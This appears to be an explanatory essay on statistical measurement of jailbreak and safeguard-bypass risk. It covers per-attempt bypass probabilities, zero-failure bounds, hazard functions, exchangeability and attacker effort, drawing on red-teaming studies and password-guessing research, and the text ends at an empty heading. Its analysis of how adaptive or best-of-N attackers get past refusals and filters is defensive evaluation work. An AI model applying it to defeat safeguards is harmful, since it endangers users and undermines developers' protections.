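# Whether a fixed per-attempt bypass probability exists against adaptive attackers

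## What a fixed per-attempt probability assumes

Developers use safeguards to stop AI systems from giving harmful help or obeying attackers. These include refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests, and filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Developers test safeguards by attacking them, often thousands of times, and often summarize the results as the per-attempt bypass probability, the chance that one attack gets through. This number is easy to work with because it treats every attack as an independent attempt with the same chance of success. Real attackers search, learn from refusals and reuse what worked before, and there is some dispute over whether a fixed probability still describes them well.

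Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to explain how to make a certain poison, and two testers try to get the recipe from it. Each prompt they send is an attempt, and each recipe they get is a bypass. The first tester sends 1,000 prompts that someone wrote before the chatbot existed. These prompts are a static attack set, because they stay the same whatever the chatbot answers. The second tester is an adaptive attacker, which means he chooses each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. After a refusal, he guesses what triggered it and writes his next prompt accordingly. Both testers may report 1,000 attempts and no bypasses, which would make their results look the same.

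"Attempt" has no standard meaning. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) set an automated attacker against AI agents and count a whole strategy, which can run to ten turns of conversation, as one attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on a safeguard that human testers attacked for thousands of hours, measures effort in hours, estimated from the periods when participants were sending queries. The choice of unit changes the measured bypass probability. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) cites the model card of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Nobody outside the company can work out the chance that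 a single response is harmful, which is the risk a user would face.

### The two assumptions

A Bernoulli trial, after the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, is a random experiment with exactly two possible outcomes, success and failure. From the attacker's side a bypass is the success. Anyone who describes a whole series of attempts by one fixed probability p is treating the series as a run of Bernoulli trials, and is assuming two things about it:

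- Every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding.
- The outcomes are independent, so that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the result of another.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and an attacker picks one prompt at random from a pool in which 1% work, then sends it 100 times. Before he starts, each attempt has the same 1% chance of success, but the outcomes aren't independent because every attempt repeats the result of the first. His chance of at least one bypass is therefore 1%, whereas 100 independent attempts would give him a 63% chance. Suppose instead that the chatbot draws its answers at random and the attacker works through a list of different prompts, some with a 5% chance of success and others with a 0.01% chance. The outcomes may well be independent, but no single p applies to every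 attempt.

A static attack set does not guarantee independence either. Kaur points out that people generate the prompts in such sets from a modest number of templates, and that prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family, the usual statistical correction reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal size, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. Researchers nonetheless commonly treat the prompts as independent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen incoming prompts, puts a standard binomial confidence interval around the share of conversations in which the attack worked, and uses significance tests that assume the prompts are independent.

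*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows p to differ between harmful requests, but assumes that attempts at the same request are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is much more realistic than using one p for all requests, since some requests are easier to get past a safeguard than others. It still doesn't account for an attacker who gets better or worse over successive attempts.

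### From one attempt to many

If both assumptions hold, the arithmetic is short. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independence allows the probabilities to be multiplied, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one bypass in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
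| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for his first success, and if p is small, he has about a 63% chance of succeeding within that many attempts.

The formula also explains why success rates from different studies are so hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an openly available language model, in which one attack scored 89% and the other 31%. For the higher-scoring attack, the original researchers sampled 392 responses to each request and in effect counted a success if any of them broke the rules. For the other, they sampled only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding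 at least once in 392 tries. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence about which attack is better.

The formula also works in reverse. If attackers got through on a share r of their targets within K attempts, the implied chance per attempt is roughly 1 − (1 − r)^(1/K). Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, from a company that makes security-testing software, gives this conversion but cautions that when the attacker adapts, the result only summarizes the whole search and may not be the true chance of success at any step.

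### Reading a run of failures

Tests of strong safeguards often end without a single bypass. The observed success rate is then zero, but few people would conclude that a bypass is impossible. A better question is how large p could be without making the clean result surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the answer is the value of p at which n failures in a row have a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

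p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It came into general use through medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. The bound is one-sided, so it limits only how high p might be. Some statisticians prefer the upper end of a two-sided interval, as in the teaching note *single event*, which sets the probability of a clean run at 2.5% and gives a slightly higher figure, about 3.7/n.

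Kaur applies the one-sided bound to AI testing. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a tester using 520 prompts would still see no harmful responses 59% of the time, and would need at least 2,995 prompts to bring that below 5%.

If both assumptions hold for the tester whose 1,000 prompts all failed, her 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), which is 0.299%, or about three bypasses in a thousand attempts. If the true p equals that bound, another 1,000 attempts would, by the definition of the bound, have a 5% chance of all failing. Her result is therefore compatible with a 95% chance of at least one bypass in the next 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5%, she would need to show that p is about 0.005% or less,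 which would take about 58,400 attempts without a bypass.

The 95% uses the worst value of p that the data allow, so it is not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) illustrate this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* with a standard medical example, in which radiologists try a new contrast agent on 167 patients and see no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the agent they had been using for years caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Hardly anyone who knew this would put the new agent's risk at 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead start with a prior, a probability distribution for what one believes about p before seeing the data. With a prior centred on the old agent's record, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.022%.

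The choice of prior matters just as much for the chatbot, even with the same data and the same fixed p. If the tester regards every value of p as equally likely beforehand, her 1,000 failures leave about a 50% chance of at least one bypass in the next 1,000 attempts. If she uses the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also often choose when they want to assume little, the chance is about 29%. If she treats the observed rate of zero as the true rate, the chance is zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that supposedly neutral priors of this kind are not neutral when the count is zero, and that people should use what they know. Someone testing a new safeguard seldom has a record like the old contrast agent's, so it is reasonable to report the bound, provided that readers treat it as an upper limit. The bound also assumes independent attempts. The adaptive tester cannot put his own 1,000 attempts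 into the formula, because Kaur counts a campaign in which each probe depends on the last as one trial.

### The hazard

To describe an attacker whose chances change, one needs a quantity that can change with them. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines last, has one in the hazard. Talokar and colleagues carry it over to attacks on AI agents. Let S be the number of the first attempt that succeeds. The hazard at attempt s is

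h(s) = Pr(S = s, given that S ≥ s),

or in words, the chance that the next attempt works when all the earlier ones have failed.

The chance that a safeguard withstands n attempts is then (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)). If the hazard equals p at every attempt, this simplifies to (1 − p)^n and the earlier formulas apply. A fixed p is thus the special case of a flat hazard. This case is peculiar because it implies that an attacker who has failed 10,000 times is exactly as likely to succeed on the next attempt as on the first.

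Some attackers do not have a fixed per-attempt probability of success. Suppose exactly one prompt in a list of 1,000 works, and it works every time. If an attacker tries the prompts in random order without repeating any, the hazard (the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed) is 1/1,000 at the start, 1/999 after one failure, 1/500 after 500 failures, and 1 if only the last prompt remains. For an attacker who tries the most promising ideas first, the hazard may instead fall as the remaining ideas get weaker. Both effects can occur with an adaptive attacker, who learns from failures while running short of ideas, and there is no way to tell in advance which will be larger.

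### Why evaluators want a single number

Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers routinely cite attack success rates as evidence that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a new protection has helped. Developers put similar results in the safety reports they publish with new models, and according to Kaur, regulators have begun to rely on such evaluations as their main evidence.

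The other use is forecasting what happens at scales too large to test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. An attacker can also automate thousands of attempts at a single request, far more than most evaluators can run for every request they want to test. Feng and colleagues therefore try to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts per request from 100. Their average error is 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This result is encouraging, but it applies to an attacker who draws each attempt independently and learns nothing from earlier ones.

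Comparing safeguards by p assumes that p is a property of the safeguard alone, but Kaur argues that a measured rate also depends on the attacker's procedure and the scoring rule. Forecasting with p assumes that it stays constant while the attacker works. If p is fixed above zero, the chance of at least one bypass approaches 1 as attempts accumulate, but this may not hold if the per-attempt probability can change. We therefore still need to settle what p is a property of, whether it stays fixed, and when persistence makes a bypass certain.

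## Theory: does the probability belong to the safeguard or to the safeguard and its attacker

A safeguard fails more often on some inputs than on others, and attackers send some inputs more often than others. The per-attempt bypass probability p combines the two. Let a(x) be the chance that the attacker's next attempt is the input x, and let f(x) be the chance that the safeguard fails when it receives x. Adding up over all possible inputs gives

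p = Σ a(x) × f(x).

The function a is the attack distribution and belongs to the attacker. Only f belongs to the safeguard, and it applies to only one configuration, because changing the operator's standing instructions to the model or the randomness of the model's answers can change f.

Most tests estimate the sum without separating its parts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* separates them by estimating f(x) for each query, in some experiments from 100 or 500 responses per query. It reports that many queries the model refuses almost every time still have a small chance of working. A tester who draws one response per query cannot tell such a query from one that never works.

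Suppose all inputs fall into three families. The safeguard never fails on family A, fails 0.1% of the time on family B, and fails 20% of the time on family C. A novice who has never heard of family C sends inputs from A 90% of the time and from B 10% of the time. His p is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.001 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. An expert who has found family C sends only inputs from C and succeeds 20% of the time, 2,000 times as often as the novice against the same safeguard.

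| Share of attempts in A / B / C | Chance per attempt | Chance of a bypass in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 / 0 (novice) | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 89.9 / 10 / 0.1 | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 2.04% | 87% |
| 0 / 0 / 100 (expert) | 20% | over 99.9% |

Moving one attempt in a thousand from A to C would triple the novice's rate. If he makes 1,000 attempts without trying C, he has a 90% chance of seeing no bypass, and would then report a zero-failure bound of about 0.3%. That bound is correct for people who attack as he does, but the expert's rate is nearly 70 times as high. The novice's rate is also a poor guide to which family to fix. Fixing B would reduce it to zero, but the expert would still get through 20% of the time. Fixing C wouldn't change the novice's rate.

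### The analogy with reliability

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether engineers could measure security the way they measure reliability. Official ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", graded the protections built into a system, but a higher level did not guarantee that the system would resist attack better. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure that resistance directly, for example by the rate of breaches or the chance of completing a given task without one.

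In their analogy, a system's input space is the set of all inputs it could ever receive, and a fault is a region of that space in which the system fails. The usage environment determines which inputs arrive. A calendar program that mishandles 29 February will look reliable to a user who never enters that date and unreliable to one who enters only that date. Strictly speaking, then, a reliability figure describes a system together with an environment, and in security the environment includes the attackers.

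Reliability engineers can often assume that the mix of inputs, called the operational profile, stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues argue that attackers never supply a fixed profile. An attacker gives up on an approach once its possibilities seem exhausted, so those inputs become rarer. He also learns about the particular system, and part of his role is to "invent that which has not been thought of". Inputs that initially had no chance of arriving because nobody had imagined them become more likely as he works. In the formula above, a(x) therefore changes from attempt to attempt, and p stays fixed only if those changes leave the sum unchanged.

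They are less sure how much this matters. To the system's owner, a newly invented attack looks much like an unforeseen natural input, and engineers cope with those. They suggest that the difference may only require care with the details of a probabilistic treatment. This seems right, because the decomposition still works when the attack distribution shifts, although it no longer gives a constant probability.

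Reliability engineers also tend to count failures per hour of running time, which makes little sense for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues propose counting the attacker's effort instead, including money, time, skill and preparation. An attacker may study a system offline, or practise on a different one, before sending it anything. Some attacks have no useful duration. An attacker offers a bribe all at once, for example, and its chance of working depends on its size. The natural measures are then the mean effort to the next breach and the chance that the system resists an attack of a given effort. To estimate the chance of a breach within a year, an owner must also know how much effort attackers will put in during that year.

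By this standard the number of attempts is a crude measure. An attempt that took a week of practice on another model counts the same as one that took ten seconds. The count also leaves out the value of failed attempts. In an example from the paper, an attacker guesses at random from a finite list of passwords without repeating herself. She could sell her record of failed guesses to someone else, who would then have fewer passwords left to try.

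### Whose probability

Littlewood and colleagues treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so the owner and the attacker can hold different ones about the same event. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this view independently in the 1920s. *The subjective theory*, a chapter on its philosophical foundations, explains that two reasonable people with the same evidence may still disagree, so we should speak of Ms A's probability or Mr B's, not *the* probability. In security, the owner and the attacker have more reason to disagree because their evidence differs too. An owner with complete knowledge of her system would know f but not which attacks are coming, while the attacker knows what he will send but not whether it will work.

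Suppose the owner of the example safeguard knows all three failure rates and thinks there is a 70% chance that her attacker is the novice and a 30% chance that he is the expert. Her probability that the first attempt succeeds is 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%. If he is the expert and has measured family C, his probability is 20%, and neither of them has made a mistake.

Littlewood and colleagues add an all-knowing observer, whom they call "God", who sees every breach, including those that the owner or the attacker misses. If the owner's view of her system during testing was more optimistic than this observer's, she should suspect that her view of its security in live use is too optimistic as well. But they describe even this observer's figure as the true security of the system *in the testing environment*. Perfect knowledge determines f, but the probability still depends on the attack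 distribution.

### How the hazard moves

The simplest assumption in reliability theory is a flat hazard, meaning a constant chance of failure on each input. Littlewood and colleagues note that this is often a good approximation even when some inputs are more likely than others to cause a failure and successive inputs are somewhat dependent. It mainly requires that the chance of failure has no trend over time and that the dependence is limited. In security, the approximation therefore depends mainly on whether attackers cause such a trend.

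If an attacker has five ideas with success chances of 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, and tries the best ones first to save effort, his hazard falls fiftyfold between the first attempt and the last. Learning raises the hazard. If the novice discovers family C after 200 attempts, his hazard jumps from 0.01% to 20%.

The owner may see a flatter hazard than any single attacker does. Suppose attackers with the same five ideas arrive one after another, and each leaves after a success or a fifth failure. Each has about an 8.4% chance of getting through. Averaged over many attackers, the success rate is a steady 1.8% per attempt, although each attacker's hazard falls steeply. Littlewood and colleagues think that an owner in roughly this position, facing a long succession of attackers who each spend little effort, might be justified in assuming a flat hazard. If several attackers work at once, differences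 in the order of their ideas also make the hazard fall less steeply, but only partly, since attackers tend to agree on which ideas look promising.

The steady rate depends on attackers being independent. Once one attacker publishes a working method, later attackers can start with it. A steady rate also implies that if attackers are independent and similar, and succeed purely at random, only their total effort matters, so a thousand people trying once are exactly as dangerous as one person trying a thousand times. Littlewood and colleagues question this implication. A company relies on this equivalence when it invites a crowd to attack its chatbot for an afternoon and uses the result to predict how the chatbot would withstand one persistent expert. Attackers who cooperate may also do better than independent ones, because they can deliberately divide different approaches among themselves.

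The falling and rising tendencies may cancel out, making a flat hazard a reasonable approximation, or the hazard may follow a more complicated course. Littlewood and colleagues had no data to decide between these possibilities, and called for experiments with "tame" attackers. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) described a first pilot of such an experiment, and researchers have since measured how success against AI models depends on the attacker's capability. An exact cancellation would be something of a coincidence, because there is no obvious reason why an attacker's gains from learning should match his losses from running short of ideas. A flat hazard for one attacker is therefore weak evidence of a flat hazard for another.

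### Exchangeability

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, but it still justifies talk of a single p. A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. For example, three bypasses in ten attempts can occur in 120 orders, all equally likely under exchangeability, so once we know how many attempts succeeded, we learn nothing more about p from knowing which ones did.

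De Finetti proved in the 1930s that this condition is enough if the sequence can go on without limit. As Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, in *Information-theoretic de Finetti-style theorems*, state the result, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of sequences of independent and identically distributed outcomes. For an attacker, it is as if someone drew a value of p once, from some distribution μ, and every attempt then succeeded independently with that probability. A particular sequence of k attempts with s bypasses has probability

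∫ p^s × (1 − p)^(k − s) dμ(p).

A person who does not know p can treat μ as a description of her beliefs about it.

An attacker draws one prompt at random from a pool in which 1% work, and keeps sending it to a chatbot that always gives the same answer. His outcomes are exchangeable but not independent, because every attempt has the same result as the first. His per-attempt bypass probability p, which he doesn't know, is 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise.

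The owner who is unsure whether she faces the novice or the expert is in a similar position, provided that neither changes his methods. Each failure makes her think the expert less likely. Her probability that the next attempt will succeed drops from 6% at the start to 0.9% after ten failures and 0.1% after twenty, although the attacker's p never changes. The hazard in a group of attackers may likewise fall because the strong ones have already succeeded and mostly weak ones remain, so a falling hazard doesn't prove that the attackers are running out of ideas.

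A rising hazard is more informative because a fixed p cannot produce one, even if p is unknown. Failures can only lower a sensible estimate of p, so the hazard would stay flat or fall. A rise means that either p is changing or the attacker is working through a limited list.

The limited list is an exception because de Finetti's theorem fails for finite sequences, as both Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis and *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025) note. If an attacker tries 1,000 prompts in random order and exactly one works, it is equally likely to be at any position, so his outcomes are exchangeable. But he is certain to get exactly one bypass in 1,000 attempts, and no fixed p, known or unknown, would guarantee that. His chance of a bypass in the first ten attempts is 1%, close to the 0.996% for independent attempts at p = 0.1%, but over all 1,000 attempts his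 chance is 100%, compared with 63%. More generally, the first k outcomes in an exchangeable sequence of n are close to a mixture of fixed-p sequences if k is small compared with n, with an error of order k/n.

Learning breaks exchangeability, because an attacker who improves gets more of his bypasses late, and one who finds a working prompt and reuses it produces a run of failed attempts followed by a run of bypasses. Three bypasses at the end of ten attempts are then more likely than three at the beginning. Evaluators can look for this by comparing early attempts with late ones, but only if there are some bypasses, since ten failed attempts look the same in any order. When a test ends without a bypass, which is when people most want to use the zero-failure bound, the outcomes give no evidence on whether the attempts were exchangeable, so evaluators have to look at how the attacker chose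 his inputs.

De Finetti's theorem helps with the question of whether p stays fixed. But even if the attempts are exchangeable, the p in the theorem depends on both the attacker and the safeguard.

### The worst-case rate

One way to define the probability without reference to an attacker is to take the largest value of f(x) over all inputs, f_max. In the example, this worst-case rate is 20% regardless of the attacker. No input has a higher chance of success, so if the safeguard does not change and each response depends only on the current input, no attacker's chance of a bypass in n attempts can exceed 1 − (1 − f_max)^n. The formula for a fixed p therefore gives an upper bound for adaptive attackers when p is set to f_max. With a worst-case rate of 0.001%, even a perfect attacker would have at most a 1% chance in 1,000 attempts.

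Finding f_max is difficult. The worst input testers have found gives a lower bound on the worst-case rate, but the ceiling requires an upper bound. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tries to narrow the gap by extrapolation. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to predict the highest value of f(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from the ten highest values in a sample of 100 to 1,000. The predictions came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time.

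This is a good result for such small samples, but it concerns the worst query from one source. The maximum grows with the sample size and depends on who writes the queries. In one comparison, the larger of two Claude models produced a more effective best attack than the smaller one from the same number of queries. The researchers warn that deliberately searching for bad inputs, for example with an optimization program, can miss a weakness and can also turn up inputs too rare to matter in practice.

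The worst-case rate may also be too pessimistic to be very useful. If every safeguard has some input that nearly always gets through, then every safeguard has a worst-case rate close to 100%, whether that input takes an hour or a year to find.

### The least effort to a bypass

This suggests measuring the effort an attacker needs. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, propose such measures for computer networks and claim that the measures characterize the system itself, independently of the threats it faces. They reason that the number and skill of its attackers don't change the system, even though many skilled attackers are more likely to defeat it.

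Their method maps the ways one user can gain another's privileges, for example by guessing a password. Each step has a success rate λ and takes an average effort of 1/λ. The least effort is the total for the easiest chain of steps from the attacker's starting point to his target, such as an administrator's account. But to choose that chain, the attacker would have to know the whole map in advance, which Ortalo and colleagues consider unrealistic. They therefore also calculate the mean effort for attackers who explore, which requires assuming how they explore. An attacker with "total memory" keeps every untried option open, while a "memoryless" attacker considers only the options at the point he has just reached and never turns back.

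The choice of attacker model can greatly change the result. Suppose a system has a single route to the target, with two steps that each need an average effort of 10, so every kind of attacker needs 20. A second route is then added, whose first step also needs 10 but whose second step needs 1,000. By the formulas in the paper, the easiest route still takes 20, and the attacker with total memory needs 19.8. The memoryless attacker needs 510, because half the time he takes the new route and gets stuck on it. Judged by the memoryless attacker's effort, the system is about 25 times more secure than before, even though the new route is an added weakness.

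Ortalo and colleagues saw the same kind of disagreement on a real network with more than 100 workstations and about 700 users. They examined it daily for 13 months from June 1995. Once, a newly opened path to the administrators' group lowered the mean effort for the attacker with total memory and raised it for the memoryless one. They also tracked the lowest-effort routes to two targets, but these changed only three times in total, too rarely to help much in monitoring the network.

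The effort for a single step also depends on the attacker. Ortalo and colleagues count existing attack tools and the attacker's computing power among the factors that determine it, and in their experiment they assigned the values rather arbitrarily, on a scale of four levels a factor of ten apart. This dependence on the attacker undermines the claim that the measure is independent of the threats. The measure still assumes a standard attacker, and a new tool can lower the effort without any change to the system.

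The same is true of the three families of input. An attacker who knows everything needs five attempts on average, which is 1 divided by the worst-case rate. A real attacker's main difficulty is finding family C, and how hard that is depends on what he already knows.

### Comparing safeguards with a standard attacker

A measured p can still be useful for comparing safeguards. If two safeguards face the same attack distribution, a(x) is the same in both sums, and any difference in p must come from f. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to fix a threat model, which specifies the requests attackers want answered, what counts as success, and the conditions attackers work under, much like quoting a machine's reliability for a stated environment. Ortalo and colleagues defend their own measure on similar grounds, since they care more about whether a system's security is improving than about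 its absolute level.

The standard has to include the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses from Llama 2 to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for single responses stayed at around 20%, except under the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the responses became more random, because randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests while raising it above zero for others. For example, if 20 requests in 100 always work and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% for both one attempt and 49. If instead all 100 requests work 20% of the time, the rate is still 20% for one attempt but over 99.9% for 49.

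Scoring can also distort an otherwise fair comparison. Researchers often use another model to judge which attacks succeeded, and this judge may make different mistakes on different systems. In one example from the paper, two systems each truly fail half the time, and the judge scores 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

Even with the scoring settled, the ranking applies only to the standard attacker. Suppose the example safeguard, which fails 0%, 0.1% and 20% of the time on families A, B and C, has a rival that fails 0%, 1% and 1% of the time. The original does ten times better than the rival against the novice (0.01% versus 0.1%) but twenty times worse against the expert (20% versus 1%). A developer choosing between them needs to know which attackers to expect, and she can't learn that from a test that uses the novice's inputs.

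Forecasting is harder still. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that queries in live use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and its misuse experiments use non-adaptive attackers. The researchers acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. They suggest a small public trial as one way to bring the test closer to real use, but note that this does not address changes over time. An evaluator can use the standard attacker's p to predict how that attacker would fare in a longer campaign, as long as he keeps drawing from the same distribution, but she cannot use it to predict how long a different attacker will take to find family C or how much everyone else's chances will improve once that attacker shares it.

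## Theory: when persistence makes a bypass certain

Littlewood and colleagues asked whether an attacker with unlimited effort is certain to breach a system eventually. He is if his probability of success per attempt is fixed above zero. If that probability changes as he works, the answer depends on its sum over all attempts. He can have some chance of success at every attempt and still have a good chance of never succeeding.

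### The sum rule

As before, the chance that the safeguard withstands n attempts is

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

If every hazard is below 1, S(n) falls to zero exactly when the hazards add up to infinity.

The proof uses two inequalities, 1 − h ≤ e^(−h) and S(n) ≥ 1 − H, where H is the sum of the first n hazards. The first gives S(n) ≤ e^(−H), so S(n) goes to zero if H grows without limit. If the hazards have a finite total, then from some attempt onwards the remaining ones add up to less than a half. The second inequality, applied to those attempts, gives the safeguard a better than even chance of withstanding all of them. It also has a positive chance of lasting until that point, because no earlier hazard equals 1, so it has a positive chance of never failing.

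The same inequalities put the chance of a bypass between 1 − e^(−H) and H, where H is the sum of the hazards. If the hazards add up to 0.1, the chance is between 9.5% and 10%, and if they add up to 3, it is at least 95%.

The attempts need not be independent, because each hazard already takes all the earlier failures into account. But the rule works only for hazards, not for the chances of success calculated before the first attempt. For the attacker who keeps resending one prompt to a chatbot that always gives the same answer, each attempt has a 1% chance when calculated in advance, and over endless attempts these chances add up to infinity. But his hazard is zero after the first failure, so he gains nothing by persisting.

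### Four cases

| Hazard at attempt t | Bypass within 10 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 1,000,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1/t | 26% | 53% | 76% | 100% |
| 0.1/t² | 14.8% | 15.6% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 1,000 candidates, one works, no repeats | 1.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a constant hazard of 0.1%, the chance of a bypass reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 95% after 2,995.

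A hazard of 0.1/t starts at 10% and falls to 0.01% by the thousandth attempt. A bypass is still certain eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it grows slowly, and its first million terms add up to only about 14.4. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the safeguard's chance of survival by about a fifth. An attacker facing this hazard reaches a 50% chance of a bypass after about 530 attempts, sooner than under the constant hazard, but needs about 5 trillion attempts to reach 95%. The average wait for a bypass is infinite, even though a bypass is certain.

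If the hazard on attempt t is 0.1/t², the hazards add up to 0.164 over infinitely many attempts, and the safeguard has an 84% chance of never being bypassed. Most of the risk comes from the first few attempts, so an attacker who has failed ten times has less than a 1% chance of ever succeeding, although the hazard never reaches zero.

The search without repeats falls outside the sum rule because its last hazard is 1. An attacker with M candidates is certain to succeed by attempt M only if he knows that one of them works. A rising hazard does not guarantee success if he can run out of candidates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that his list of 1,000 contains a working prompt. His hazard rises from 0.05% at the first attempt to 0.1% at the last, but his overall chance of success is 50%. After 500 failures, the chance that the list contains a working prompt has dropped to one in three.

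### Requests that no attempt can bypass

Success rates usually cover many requests, some of which may be impossible to bypass with the method under test. Suppose 20% are impossible and each attempt at any other request has a 1% chance of success. The share of requests bypassed at least once after n attempts per request is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.99^n), which is 51% after 100 attempts and about 80%, its upper limit, after 1,000. This limit protects only against an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request, which may be among the impossible ones. An attacker who would be satisfied with any of the answers can give up on the hard requests and try others.

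Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a general formula for the case in which each request has its own fixed chance. If s is the chance that one response to a request is safe, the share of requests still unbypassed after k independent responses is the average of s^k. For large k, this average depends almost entirely on the safest requests, and under a mild assumption about how those are distributed it approaches

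c × Γ(ν + 1) × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν).

Here e^(−μ) is the highest value that s can approach, Γ is the gamma function (a constant for any given ν), and ν measures how rare requests near that highest value are. If μ is above zero, every request has at least some minimum chance of a bypass at each attempt, and the share of failures shrinks exponentially with k. If μ is zero and ν is not, some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, and the share of failures shrinks only as a power of k. If both are zero, the formula reduces to c, the share of requests that are perfectly safe, which more attempts cannot reduce.

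The power law is another form of the 0.1/t case, because if survival falls like k^(−ν), the hazard falls like ν/k. Suppose each request has a fixed bypass chance, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. The average chance is 10%, but about half of the requests have a chance below 0.1%. For a request picked at random, the hazard at attempt t is then exactly 0.1/t. It falls only because easier requests tend to be bypassed earlier, so the remaining ones are increasingly the hard ones.

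### Guessing the likeliest option first

Password guessing shows how steeply a hazard can fall when the attacker knows what to try first. Bonneau (2012), in *The science of guessing*, measured how often each password occurred among nearly 70 million Yahoo users, with the passwords themselves masked. His model attacker knows these frequencies and tries the most common password on every account, then the next most common, and so on. Converted into guesses per account, Bonneau's estimates are:

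| Share of accounts opened | Guesses per account |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1 |
| 1.8% | 10 |
| 25% | about 55,000 |
| 50% | about 2.1 million |
| 75% | about 106 million |

The larger figures rest partly on a statistical model of rare passwords. Bonneau rounds the success rate of ten guesses to "around 1%" for engineers. The first guess opens about one account in 93, while a guess between the 50% and 75% marks opens on average about 2.4 accounts in a billion.

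The attacker's list doesn't have to match the targets perfectly. Bonneau tried lists of 1,000 passwords from speakers of one language on the accounts of speakers of another, and the worst mismatch, a Vietnamese list used on French accounts, cut the success rate by a factor of 4.8. An attacker who knows roughly what works on similar targets can get most of the early gains.

If passwords have a maximum length, an attacker who keeps guessing is certain to succeed eventually because the list of possible passwords is finite. But the search can take too long to be practical. In a 2009 leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou, more than twenty users appeared to have random 128-bit strings as passwords. Bonneau calculates that these accounts raise the average number of guesses per account to at least 2^106, which would take more than 2,000 trillion years at a billion guesses a second.

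Real attackers stop long before this, and many systems stop them sooner. Bonneau cites recommended limits of three and ten guesses per account, although many sites set none. A limit of ten protects about 98% of accounts from his model attacker, but across 70 million accounts the attacker would still get into more than a million. Likewise, a limit on attempts per request or per user can still allow many bypasses in total when there are many requests and users.

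### Repeating a prompt to a language model

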